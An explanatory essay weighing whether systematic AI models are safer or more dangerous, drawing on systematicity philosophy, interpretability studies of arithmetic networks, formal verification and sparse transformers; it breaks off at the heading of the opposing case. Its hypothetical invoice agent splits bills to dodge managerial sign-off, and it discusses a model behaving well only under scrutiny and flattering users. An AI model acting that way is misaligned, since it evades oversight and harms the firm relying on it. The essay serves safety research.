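# Would more systematic AI models be safer or more dangerous?

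## What it means for an AI model to be systematic

An AI model is systematic to the extent that it handles related cases by the same general rules, so an observer can predict from one case how it will handle the others. A patchy model relies on many local habits, which work in familiar cases but may be inconsistent with one another. These habits are often heuristics, shortcuts that give the right answer in some cases without following the general rule. The difference is one of degree, and a single model can be systematic in its grammar but patchy in its arithmetic.

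AI safety researchers disagree about whether systematic models would be safer than patchy ones. Some think they would be, because people could predict and check what such models do. Others fear that a systematic model with a wrong goal would pursue it coherently in every new situation, and some of them conclude that a patchy model would be less dangerous.

Both sides start from the fact that one rule can cover many cases. An inspector who finds a rule that covers a thousand cases learns something about all of them, including the ones nobody has tested, but a fault in the rule also affects every case that involves it. It is therefore more useful to ask what exactly in the model is systematic than whether systematicity is good. Philosophers and cognitive scientists drew the distinctions this requires long before anyone applied them to AI safety.

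### John, Mary and the phrase book

The modern use of the word goes back to 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". They contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book. A traveller can memorise one line without being able to say anything on the next, but nobody knows their native language that way. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, reads the connection as a dependence between capacities, in which the thinker would not have one without the other. The claim is about what people are able to think, not what they believe. Someone can believe that humans walk dogs without believing that dogs walk humans.

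Fodor and Pylyshyn used this observation to argue against neural networks as a theory of the mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reconstructs their argument, they held that thought is systematic by psychological law and that an adequate theory must explain this law. They thought only mental symbols that combine like words in a sentence could explain it. A network would therefore either operate on such symbols, and so not be a rival to the symbolic theory, or leave the law unexplained. They did not deny that a network could be systematic, but nothing about networks in general requires it. An engineer can build a network that can represent John loving Mary only if it can also represent Mary loving John, or one that can represent the first but not the second.

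Some defenders of networks doubted that human thought is that systematic. Others argued that a network can encode the parts of a thought across many nodes at once, without a separate symbol for each part. Kenneth Aizawa's objection was more awkward because it applied to the symbolic side too. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) retells his example. Take a machine with a vocabulary of six words: John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but blocks the same sentences with the names swapped. The machine builds each sentence from meaningful parts, and the sentence's meaning follows from those parts and their order. Philosophers call this compositional structure. Even so, the machine can represent that John loves Mary but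 not that Mary loves John.

Compositional structure, then, does not guarantee systematic behaviour. In *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, Phillips (2007) reviews the book in which Aizawa made this case at length, and concludes from it that neither camp can explain systematicity without an ad hoc assumption. Phillips also expects working modellers to blame Aizawa's standard of explanation, which comes from the history of astronomy, before they blame their own theories. For AI, the dispute about explanation matters less than one result of it, which is that a model's systematicity depends on how its designers built it and what it learned. People therefore have to test for it, because they cannot infer it from the architecture.

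Fodor and Pylyshyn did not think systematicity was all or nothing. Aizawa points out that they allowed for some "patchiness" even in natural languages, and admitted they were unsure how systematic those languages are. For example, someone who understands "kicked" and "bucket" can't work out from those words alone what "kicked the bucket" means.

### A wider ideal

A model could pass every test of the John-and-Mary kind and still contradict itself from one day to the next. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, thinks the debate of 1988 overshadowed an older and more demanding ideal, familiar to Kant and his contemporaries, and he gives the two senses separate names. Microsystematicity concerns the inner build of single thoughts, the fact that they consist of parts that a thinker can recombine. Macrosystematicity concerns how a whole body of thought hangs together. Queloz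 measures it on five dimensions:

- consistency, the absence of contradictions;
- coherence, which requires that claims support one another;
- comprehensiveness, the absence of gaps;
- principledness, which requires that particular claims fall under general principles;
- parsimony, which requires that the principles be few.

These qualities come in degrees and can conflict. A thinker who wants to cover more cases may need more principles, which makes their thinking less parsimonious. Queloz treats having all the qualities together as an ideal that people work towards and rarely reach. He gives five reasons for asking something similar of AI. One is that people cannot properly understand an output unless they can see how it connects to other claims.

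The sense of "systematic" that matters for safety combines Fodor and Pylyshyn's idea that one case depends on another with Queloz's idea of a small set of general principles. Like the wider ideal, it doesn't guarantee correctness. A body of thought, such as a thorough conspiracy theory, can do well on all five dimensions and still be wrong.

### What a model does and what happens inside it

Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about the structure of mental representations, but most tests of AI models measure performance. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers keep confusing the two. Behavioural systematicity is regularity in what a model does, and representational systematicity is regularity in the internal structure that produces the behaviour.

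Psychologists have found that an animal can pass a test of relational reasoning without reasoning about relations. In one classic experiment, an animal sees a pair of items, such as two red shapes, and must choose which of two other pairs matches it better, two blue shapes or one red and one blue. An animal that picks the two blue shapes seems to grasp the relation "same". Later work showed that certain animals were responding only to how much variety a set of items contained.

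Tests of AI models have the same weakness. SCAN, a benchmark from 2018, tests whether a network can translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its 20,910 commands use only 13 different words. In one version, the researchers withheld up to 99% of the training examples at random. Vegner and colleagues note that even with 98% withheld, every test command without an "and" or similar connective still appeared in the training data, eight times on average. They recommend grading tests by a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic system can handle new combinations of familiar words, as long as each word is in a grammatical position it has held before. A system at the middle level can also do this inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic system can handle words in positions they have never held, including inside embedded clauses.

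If a model can pass a test by using shortcuts, passing shows nothing about its internal workings. If the test requires a general rule and the model passes, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has structured representations. Vegner and colleagues would want confirmation from mechanistic interpretability, which uses a network's weights and activations to work out which algorithm it carries out. Failure is also ambiguous. A model may contain the general rule but fail because another component spoils the result, much as a child may know where a hidden toy is and not bother to reach for it.

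This matters for any safety argument that relies on testing. A model that seems to follow a rule in every test may instead be relying on a collection of separate habits, which may fail on the first case outside the tests.

### Two ways to learn arithmetic

Interpretability researchers have found an example near each end of the scale, both in networks doing arithmetic. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but the contrast between them is unusually clear.

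In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 50 is 150, which wraps around to 37. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

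For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training pairs. It soon got all of them right but did badly on other pairs. Its scores then barely moved until about pass 9,400, while a general method formed inside it alongside the memorised answers. Between then and about pass 14,000, the network lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking". Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, drove it here, because the general method needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not grok.

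The method itself works by rotation. Picture a wheel with 113 evenly spaced marks. To add 100 and 50, turn the wheel by 100 marks and then by 50 more; it passes its starting point once and stops at 37. The network does this with trigonometry:

1. It converts each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
2. It combines these, using the addition formulas taught in school, into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
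3. It scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct sum.

With a single wheel, the best wrong answers would score about 0.998, only slightly below the right answer's score. The network therefore uses five wheels, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. All five peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. When the researchers deleted these five frequencies, performance fell to chance, but deleting the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

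General-purpose language models turned out to work quite differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of them, including Meta's Llama3-8B, with no extra training in arithmetic. They ran a model on a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activity with its activity on an unrelated problem such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the answer shifted. The components they identified this way accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on such problems. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough.

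Most of those neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. The sum 226 − 68 fits several patterns, and each matching neuron adds a little to the score for 158, which ends up with the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". They concluded that the models used neither a general algorithm, like the column arithmetic children learn, nor memorised sums.

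In the sample checked, the sums the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than the sums it got right, but the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was somewhat weaker. Some heuristics have gaps, such as a neuron that responds to most sums whose first number is even but misses a few. Pythia-6.9B, which has published training snapshots, already relied mostly on heuristics at the earliest snapshot with good arithmetic. Its final set of heuristics built up gradually from there, with no late jump that fixed these weaknesses.

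The two studies also show how damage spreads. In Llama3-8B, silencing all the neurons of one heuristic type cut accuracy on the sums that fitted the pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. The rotation network uses every wheel for every sum, so deleting any one of the five made it markedly worse at its whole task. This is about the closest that arithmetic comes to the dispute over safety, but neither study concerns goals. Nanda and colleagues studied a tiny network with a single task. Nikankin and colleagues warn that they defined the heuristic types themselves, and that their models process a number such as 226 as one unit, so a model that processes each digit separately might work differently.

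It is harder to say how systematic current models are. Queloz thinks the narrow challenge of 1988 has lost much of its force. He cites a 2023 result by Lake and Baroni, who trained networks over many small learning episodes until they could recombine familiar parts in new ways. Eponon and colleagues disagree, arguing in 2026 that AI systems still recombine poorly because of their architecture. But much of their evidence is old, including SCAN and a study in which mathematics models that could solve competition problems failed at two primary-school problems chained together. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so these results are weak evidence about models at the end of 2026. Their case also rests on Aizawa's point that the architecture permits systematic behaviour without ensuring it, which does not depend on which models were tested. Higher scores would not prove that models are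 systematic, since better heuristics could produce them too.

### Three things that can be systematic

"Systematic" can describe a model's knowledge and skills, its aims and conduct, or its internal mechanism. Something can be systematic in one of these senses but not another. A pocket calculator, for example, is perfectly systematic at arithmetic but has no aims. A person can also have one fixed ambition without any talent for achieving it.

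A model's aims and conduct are systematic to the degree that its choices, across situations and over time, serve one consistent set of goals. This property is called goal coherence. People who worry about systematic models usually have in mind a model with high goal coherence that pursues a misaligned goal, meaning one its developers did not intend. They also worry about how a model might become like this. One possible route is what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. A separate worry is emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after a model trains on a narrow set of harmful examples. The model seems to generalise a bad lesson, but whether it does so evenly is an empirical question.

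Goal coherence is easy to confuse with error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that varies between repeated attempts at the same task. A model can pursue one fixed goal but fail in a different way on each attempt, which gives it high goal coherence and high error-incoherence. A model can also have low error-incoherence because it repeats the same mistake on every attempt at a given task, even though its mistakes on different tasks serve no common goal.

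People who hope to check systematic models are mostly thinking about skills and mechanism. Their most ambitious tool is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property on every input the proof covers. Such a proof is easier to imagine for five rotating wheels than for a few thousand overlapping heuristics. People who fear systematic models are mostly thinking about aims. Much of the disagreement is therefore about different properties, and someone could consistently want a model's mechanism to be systematic while fearing that it would pursue goals systematically.

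### Two agents that pay invoices

Suppose a firm that makes pumps tries out two AI agents, models that can read documents and make payments by themselves, to handle its invoices. Both learn from the same five years of records, in which human clerks paid some invoices and held others back. The firm wants to pay only for goods that it ordered and received. But in those five years the goods always arrived before the invoice, so the records contain no example of an invoice for missing goods, and an agent can ignore deliveries without doing worse in training.

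One agent is systematic and has learned a single rule: pay any invoice that matches an order and that the firm has not already paid. The other is patchy and has learned cues. A familiar letterhead, an attached delivery slip and the words "final reminder" each raise its score for paying. A suspiciously round total or an amount far above what the supplier usually charges lowers the score. Both agents agree with the clerks almost every time on old invoices that the firm kept back for testing, so the results don't show which agent is systematic.

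Then a €48,000 invoice headed "final reminder" arrives from a new supplier abroad, in a layout neither agent has seen. The firm did order the valves it lists, but the ship carrying them has not docked. The systematic agent reads the invoice easily, finds the order and pays, as it would for any supplier, layout or amount as long as an order exists. The patchy agent's decision depends on details such as the strange letterhead, which lowers the score, and the reminder, which raises it. It may hold the invoice, which is the right result for a bad reason, since it would also hold a legitimate invoice from another new supplier whose valves are already in the warehouse. If the supplier sends the same bill again in a more familiar layout, the agent may well pay.

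Suppose an auditor finds one bad payment by each agent. She can work out the systematic agent's rule, search the ledger for every payment without a delivery behind it, and have the firm correct one thing. Until then, though, the firm pays for every missing shipment, and a dishonest employee who can create orders has a method that works each time. The patchy agent has probably lost less money on missing goods, but the auditor learns little from its one bad payment about where to look next. If the firm stops the agent from reacting to "final reminder", the agent will still react to the other cues.

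Now suppose the fault is in the agent's goal rather than in a rule about which invoices to pay. The firm rewarded its agents for keeping the queue of unpaid invoices short, and the systematic agent picked up a misaligned goal, a short queue, which it now uses its skill to pursue. It pays doubtful invoices, rejects tedious ones, and splits a bill for €80,000 into parts small enough not to need a manager's signature, because signatures take days. A patchy agent with the same training might learn to split one supplier's bills but still send the next large bill to the manager, as it should. That agent seems unlikely to carry out a plan against the firm, but it could easily lose money every week for reasons that nobody can list.

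## The case that systematic models are safer because they can be predicted and checked

The auditor at the pump firm worked out the systematic agent's rule from one bad payment. People who think systematic models would be safer generalise from cases like hers. They argue that observers could predict what such a model would do in untested situations, that fixing a faulty rule would fix every case it covers, and that mathematicians might even prove what the model will do.

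### Prediction and trust

A firm that hands decisions to an AI agent cannot check all of them, so it has to judge the rest by the few it has checked. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) sets two conditions for trusting any agent, human or artificial. The agent's values must be reasonable, meaning within the range a pluralistic society can accept, and coherent, so that its choice in one situation indicates what it would choose in a related one. Without coherence, even an agent that chose acceptably in every case examined might choose unacceptably in the next. The paper concludes that coherent values are probably necessary for trusting an agent outside the conditions of its training. It does not claim that coherence is sufficient, and its tests found current models less coherent than earlier research had suggested.

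Coherence could reduce the number of tests an inspector needs. Suppose she wants to know which of a thousand kinds of invoice an agent will pay, and she knows that it follows one of eight rules. If each test rules out half of the remaining candidates, three tests identify the rule and settle the other 997 cases. If the agent instead has a separate habit for each kind of invoice, three tests settle only three cases. But the inspector's method depends on the real rule being among the eight. If it isn't, she may choose the wrong rule and be mistaken about hundreds of cases at once. The pump firm was in that position, because in its old records the goods always arrived before the invoice.

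Current training methods may undermine this kind of predictability. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace several familiar failures of language models to scoring each answer separately. For example, a model agrees with one user who asks it to confirm that the flavour enhancer MSG is safe, then agrees with another who asks it to confirm that MSG is harmful. Each reply may look reasonable and earn a high reward, and the flattery shows only when someone reads the two together. Pres and colleagues also attribute to separate scoring models' failure to draw the consequences of what they have learned and their tendency to be confidently wrong.

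Their remedy is to score groups of answers. In the simplest case, the developer specifies a relation R between two inputs and a relation S that should then hold between the outputs. To discourage flattery, for example, R holds when two questions differ only in the opinion the user reveals, and S holds when the two answers mean the same. The consistency score φ is −1 if R holds and S fails, and 0 otherwise. Training then maximises L + λE[φ], where L is the usual training objective, E[φ] is the average consistency score, and λ is the weight given to consistency.

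A model can earn a perfect φ by never committing to anything, so Pres and colleagues would also keep the ordinary rewards for helpfulness. They leave open how often consistency training would make a model too rigid for tasks that call for flexibility. They also discuss a more serious worry, that strong pressure towards consistency might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, including the fact that people test it. A model with a misaligned goal could use that picture to behave well under scrutiny. They reply that deception is harder to sustain across many related questions, and that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately might report the deception. This reply depends on asking a wide enough range of questions. A model that gave the same false account of itself everywhere would pass any check that only compared its answers with each other. The more useful scores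 in their scheme are therefore the ones that compare a model's account of itself with what it does.

Queloz considers trust from the perspective of the person who receives an answer. The most basic of his five reasons for systematizing thought is that a speaker who asserts a claim and its opposite, and shows no inclination to settle the conflict, no longer seems to believe anything. His next two reasons are that people understand a claim through its connections to others, and that they test a new claim by whether it fits what they already accept. The last two are that trying to fit beliefs together exposes contradictions among the old ones, and that an orderly body of claims is easier to teach and remember.

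Of these, exposing contradictions is probably the most useful for safety. People expect judges and hospital ethics committees to show how their decisions follow from general principles, so that those affected can check that like cases were treated alike. Queloz thinks AI needs the same discipline where its decisions raise questions of fairness. He thinks how systematic a model should be depends on what it is for and who relies on it, and that a model that supplies entertaining trivia needs to be very little so. But his reasons concern the answers and justifications a model gives, and a model could give an orderly justification that had little to do with how it reached its answer. The orderliness of that justification would then be a poor guide to what the model does next.

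### Repairing a rule once

A programmer can correct a calculation with a single edit if it is defined in one place. If her colleagues have pasted slightly different copies into forty files, she has to find them all, and changing one may break other code that depends on it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to explain what can go wrong inside a neural network. If a network has one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus problems and another for arithmetic in physics problems, learning a better method for the calculus problems won't improve its arithmetic in the physics problems.

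The same holds for facts. In an example from Pres and colleagues, a model that learns that Meiji was an emperor of modern Japan should also reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. If training changes only the one answer, developers have to find the contradictions themselves. This problem is more urgent for safety repairs, because developers who discover a harmful behaviour also want to remove it in the cases they haven't found.

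Whether a repair carries over depends on the model's internal structure, and Kumar and colleagues show that behaviour can hide that structure. They took a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by looking at 15 at a time and choosing the parents of the next generation. A small network drew each picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The researchers kept the architecture of the skull network, gave it new random weights and trained it to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the standard method, and the two pictures look identical.

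The two networks have little in common internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists from layer to layer, and different neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry does not appear until the output layer. When the researchers varied single weights in the bred network, the mouth might open wider or one eye might wink, but the picture remained a skull. Varying single weights in the trained network smeared the picture in ways that matched no recognizable feature. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the information about one concept lies in disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that ought to be independent interfere with one another.

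The skull example supports the argument from correction, because small changes to the orderly network have sensible results. It also shows why developers can't rely on testing outputs alone. The researchers could compare every pixel of the skull images, a more thorough test than anyone could run on a language model, and still couldn't tell from this which network would be easy to modify. Either network would do for someone who only wanted the existing skull, but developers who expect to make corrections need systematic representations as well as systematic behaviour.

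It is less clear how far this applies to large language models. A network that draws one picture is very different from one trained on much of the internet, and Kumar and colleagues offer the comparison as an analogy. Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural and now dated. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but it may have either merged its separate methods into one or had enough separate methods to cover the familiar cases. The researchers do not know which, and they grant that enough data might make a network unify what it first learned in pieces, perhaps through something like grokking. They argue, however, that this would happen last where data are scarce. That argument has some force for safety, because situations in which a mistake would be both new and serious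 are likely to be scarce in the training data.

A unified mechanism also spreads bad repairs, as the damage to the clock-arithmetic network showed. The argument that systematic models are easier to correct therefore assumes that developers understand the rule they are changing and test the result. If they do, one general rule still seems better to have to fix than many separate ones, because its faults are easier to locate and a bad repair would show up almost anywhere the developers looked.

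### What a proof would add

Tests cover only the cases someone runs, whereas formal verification is meant to cover every case within its scope, including those an adversary would search for. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI. No system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Even when a proof is hard to find, it is easy to check, so people could have an untrusted AI write a proof and then check it with a simple, reliable program.

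Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such a program comes with a proof that it will meet a stated specification when run. They would extend the idea to hardware, so that a computer chip or a DNA-synthesis machine would not operate without a valid proof. They divide the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI's help, and expect AI to do most of the rest.

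They also expect that the powerful systems people run under this scheme will mostly not be neural networks, because the insides of language models look far too messy to verify. A network would learn a method, and mechanistic interpretability would help to extract it and turn it into ordinary code. This step depends on how systematic the network is. An engineer could write out a bag of heuristics for addition as code, but the code would get some sums wrong, so nobody could prove that it always adds correctly.

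In 2024, Tegmark and Omohundro joined David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in proposing a broader programme called "guaranteed safe AI". It requires a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification according to the model. An AI that passes verification could therefore still cause harm if the world model is inaccurate or the specification permits harmful effects.

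Part of the 2023 forecast has come true. At the time, Tegmark and Omohundro could cite a Meta system that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in one formal library, and AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research mathematics. Progress has been slower on the part about neural networks themselves. To prove that a network follows a rule, researchers first need a description of the network that is short enough to reason about and accurate enough to be useful.

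### The largest of four numbers

The clearest example of that difficulty comes from a very simple task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head, the component that draws information from other positions in the input.

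The researchers worked out the method by inspecting the weights. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. Given 12, 40, 41 and 7, it puts roughly three quarters of its attention on 41 and most of the rest on 40. It then copies whatever it attends to into the output, so 41 gets the highest score. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this hardly matters, because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

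A proof here consists of a program that calculates an accuracy figure from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the figure never exceeds the true accuracy. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of operations the program needs. They tried 102 strategies, and the results below, averaged over the 151 networks, show the trade-off.

| How the proof works | Operations | Accuracy it certifies |
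|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts of the network separately | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

Running the network on all 16.8 million sequences gives the exact answer without requiring any understanding of how the network works, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for this. The second proof reduces the computation by a factor of about four million by using part of the mechanism. Attention produces a weighted average, and an average of several things is never worse than the worst of them. The proof can therefore certify the sequence 12, 30, 41, 7 by checking simpler ones that keep its largest and last numbers, such as 12, 12, 41, 7 and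 30, 30, 41, 7. This method can underestimate the network's accuracy, because if the network fails on any of the simpler sequences, the proof counts the original as a failure even when the network gets it right.

The third proof uses more of the mechanism and avoids going through every combination of three numbers. This requires bounding different parts of the network separately and then adding the bounds, which loses most of the guarantee. Suppose the right answer leads a wrong one by 5 points. One part of the network adds 3 points to the wrong answer when the last number is 10, and another adds 3 when the last number is 50. No sequence ends in both 10 and 50, so the wrong answer never gains more than 3 points and the network is always right. But a proof that bounds each part separately has to allow for a gain of 6 points, so it cannot certify the answer.

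The last row of the table omits a refinement that reduces this kind of loss. The researchers split one component into an average, which they could handle together with the other component, and a small remainder, for which they still assumed the worst. This doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation. The split worked because they knew from the mechanism that the remainder was small.

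Further simplification was harder. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, and the product is very orderly, with a main component about 620 times as large as the next. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each matrix with a simple approximation before multiplying. When they assumed that the small errors from these approximations combined in the worst possible way, the estimated total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. In the actual networks, the errors behave like noise and do not build up this way. The researchers knew of no short explanation for this, and a proof cannot rely on it without one. They suspect that many networks have no such explanation.

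The most relevant result for the dispute about systematic models comes from comparing the 151 networks. At a fixed proof length, networks whose attention pattern was closer to a single clean component received stronger guarantees. The differences were modest, and in the family of proofs with the clearest trend, the cleanness of the pattern accounted for about 41% of the variation. All the networks had learned nearly the same method, so this compares tidy and slightly less tidy versions of one rule, but the result is consistent with the argument that systematic models are easier to verify. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade explanations of networks, with a tighter bound as the sign of an accurate explanation and a shorter proof as the sign of a simple one.

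### From toy networks to language models

Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand, for one task. A follow-up, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), outlines how to automate this. A crosscoder is a dictionary that describes the activity in several layers of a network at once as a combination of features. A procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof would work on any model that has a crosscoder. The proof bounds the error layer by layer. The error after each layer is at most K times the error before it, plus any new error the dictionary introduces, where K is an upper limit on how much the layer can magnify a small difference. If K were 2 in each of twenty layers, an error entering the first layer could grow about a millionfold by the end.

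In practice, the method gives informative bounds for single layers of small language models but not for a whole model. One source of error is that features interact, so a description that treats them one at a time misses part of what happens. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders to reduce these interactions, which makes the description easier to verify. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, these crosscoders preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% for ordinary crosscoders.

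Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the more basic question of whether the descriptions match the models. Researchers usually interpret a language model using a simpler network that imitates part of it and has features people can label. Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the twenty most active features before and after. Across nine pairings of a language model with a simpler network, the average overlap ranged from 37% to 79% of all the features on either list. In their illustration, an auditor reads features about culturing a pathogen and blocks the request. After a small change of wording, the features are about workplace culture, and the same auditor allows the request.

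They then used formal verification to bound how far a stand-in can depart from the model across all such substitutions. The later layers of GPT-2, a model from 2019, did badly. Training the stand-in with verification in mind cut the bound by about 90% in the layer they examined most closely, but they could prove that a feature would survive a change of wording for only two or three of the top twenty. They attribute much of this to GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word 21% of the time when one word was replaced with a synonym. An accurate description of a model that treats equivalent sentences differently will be unstable too. To that extent, GPT-2 is hard to check because it isn't systematic enough, as defenders of systematic models would expect. The verifiers also do not yet scale to a complete language model.

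Another approach is to build networks that people can read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They then removed as much of a network as they could while it still performed a given task, and called what was left the circuit for that task. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" transformers that were equally good at predicting code.

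One circuit determines whether the model closes quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another detects which mark opened it, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the quotation. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Freezing the rest of the network at its average activity did not hurt performance on the task, but removing the circuit ruined it.

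A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. From inspecting this circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted a fault that no earlier test had shown. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. When they tested this, the network failed as predicted, and similarly capable dense transformers failed on the same inputs.

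The example also complicates the case, because the rule the researchers found was poor. Averaging brackets is a heuristic that works on lists of ordinary length. The network was easy to check because its circuits were small and separate, so a patchy model built from a moderate number of such circuits might be easy to check too. Defenders of systematic models can answer that the number would not stay moderate. A general rule needs one inspection however many cases it covers, but each heuristic needs its own, and an inspector also has to work out what happens when several apply at once.

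Weight-sparse models are easier to read, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Although larger networks gave a better trade-off between ability and readability, the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They suggest either building readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 and looking for patterns that recur in larger models, or training a sparse counterpart to a dense model for a single important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. In a first trial of linking a sparse model to a dense one, they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across to the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. *Individual Parameters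 in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since reported that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

None of this shows that the methods will work on the models people use. Gao and colleagues themselves acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that can't be described simply. Supporters of verification have proposed some responses to this problem. Tegmark and Omohundro would verify the code that an AI writes rather than the network that wrote it. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens, which would let errors cancel as they do in practice. Verifying code seems the more promising approach for tasks that people can state exactly, such as checking a password. It offers less for tasks such as advising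 a patient, where people use a neural network because nobody knows how to write the program. Typical-case arguments might scale further, but they would not protect against an adversary who looks for unusual cases.

### A proof of the wrong thing

Suppose the pump firm obtained a proof that its systematic agent always follows its payment rule. Even if the proof were correct, the agent would pay €48,000 for valves that were still on a ship, because the proof shows only that the agent meets its specification, and the specification leaves out deliveries.

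Tegmark and Omohundro know that safety is hard to specify formally, which is one reason they want people to keep control of the specification. Some properties are easy to state, such as that nobody should gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They recognise that a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder to formalise, and they propose starting with the easier ones, many of which would be valuable in themselves. Securing computers and power grids against attack would limit what a dangerous AI could do, even if nobody could formally define a safe AI.

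Properties that sound right can also fail to capture what matters. In an extreme example from Ladner and Althoff, someone who wants a stable description of a model builds a stand-in that always displays the same harmless features, whatever the model is doing. The stand-in would score perfectly for stability, and an auditor who relied on it would approve everything. Ladner and Althoff therefore require proof that the stand-in matches the model before they give its stability any weight.

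In the experiment with four numbers, the guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows for errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, although the networks actually fail on about 13,000. The guarantee is for an average that counts every sequence equally, but an adversary would not choose sequences at random. For a safety property such as never revealing a password, a useful guarantee would have to cover every input, because a high average could hide the few inputs that make the model reveal the password.

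Defenders can reply that people can at least argue about a written specification. If the pump firm had tried to prove that its agent never pays before delivery, the proof would have failed, and the attempt might well have produced the valves as a counterexample. But someone would still have had to think of deliveries, and nothing in five years of records would have prompted them. The rule itself is a better safeguard in this case, because it is short enough to read and the firm needs no proof to benefit from it. A warehouse clerk who read "pay any invoice that matches an order and has not already been paid" would probably ask what happens when the goods are late. The same clerk could read thousands of cues about letterheads and round totals without noticing that none mentioned deliveries.

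That safeguard is weaker when the fault lies in the agent's goal. The agent whose goal is a short queue of unpaid invoices might provably never pay before delivery and still split large bills. The firm could forbid each trick it discovered and prove that the agent complied. To rule out undiscovered tricks, it would have to find the goal inside the agent and read it as the clerk read the payment rule. So far, researchers have fully read only circuits that handle simple tasks, such as choosing which of two quotation marks to print.

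## The case that systematic models are more dangerous because they pursue goals consistently

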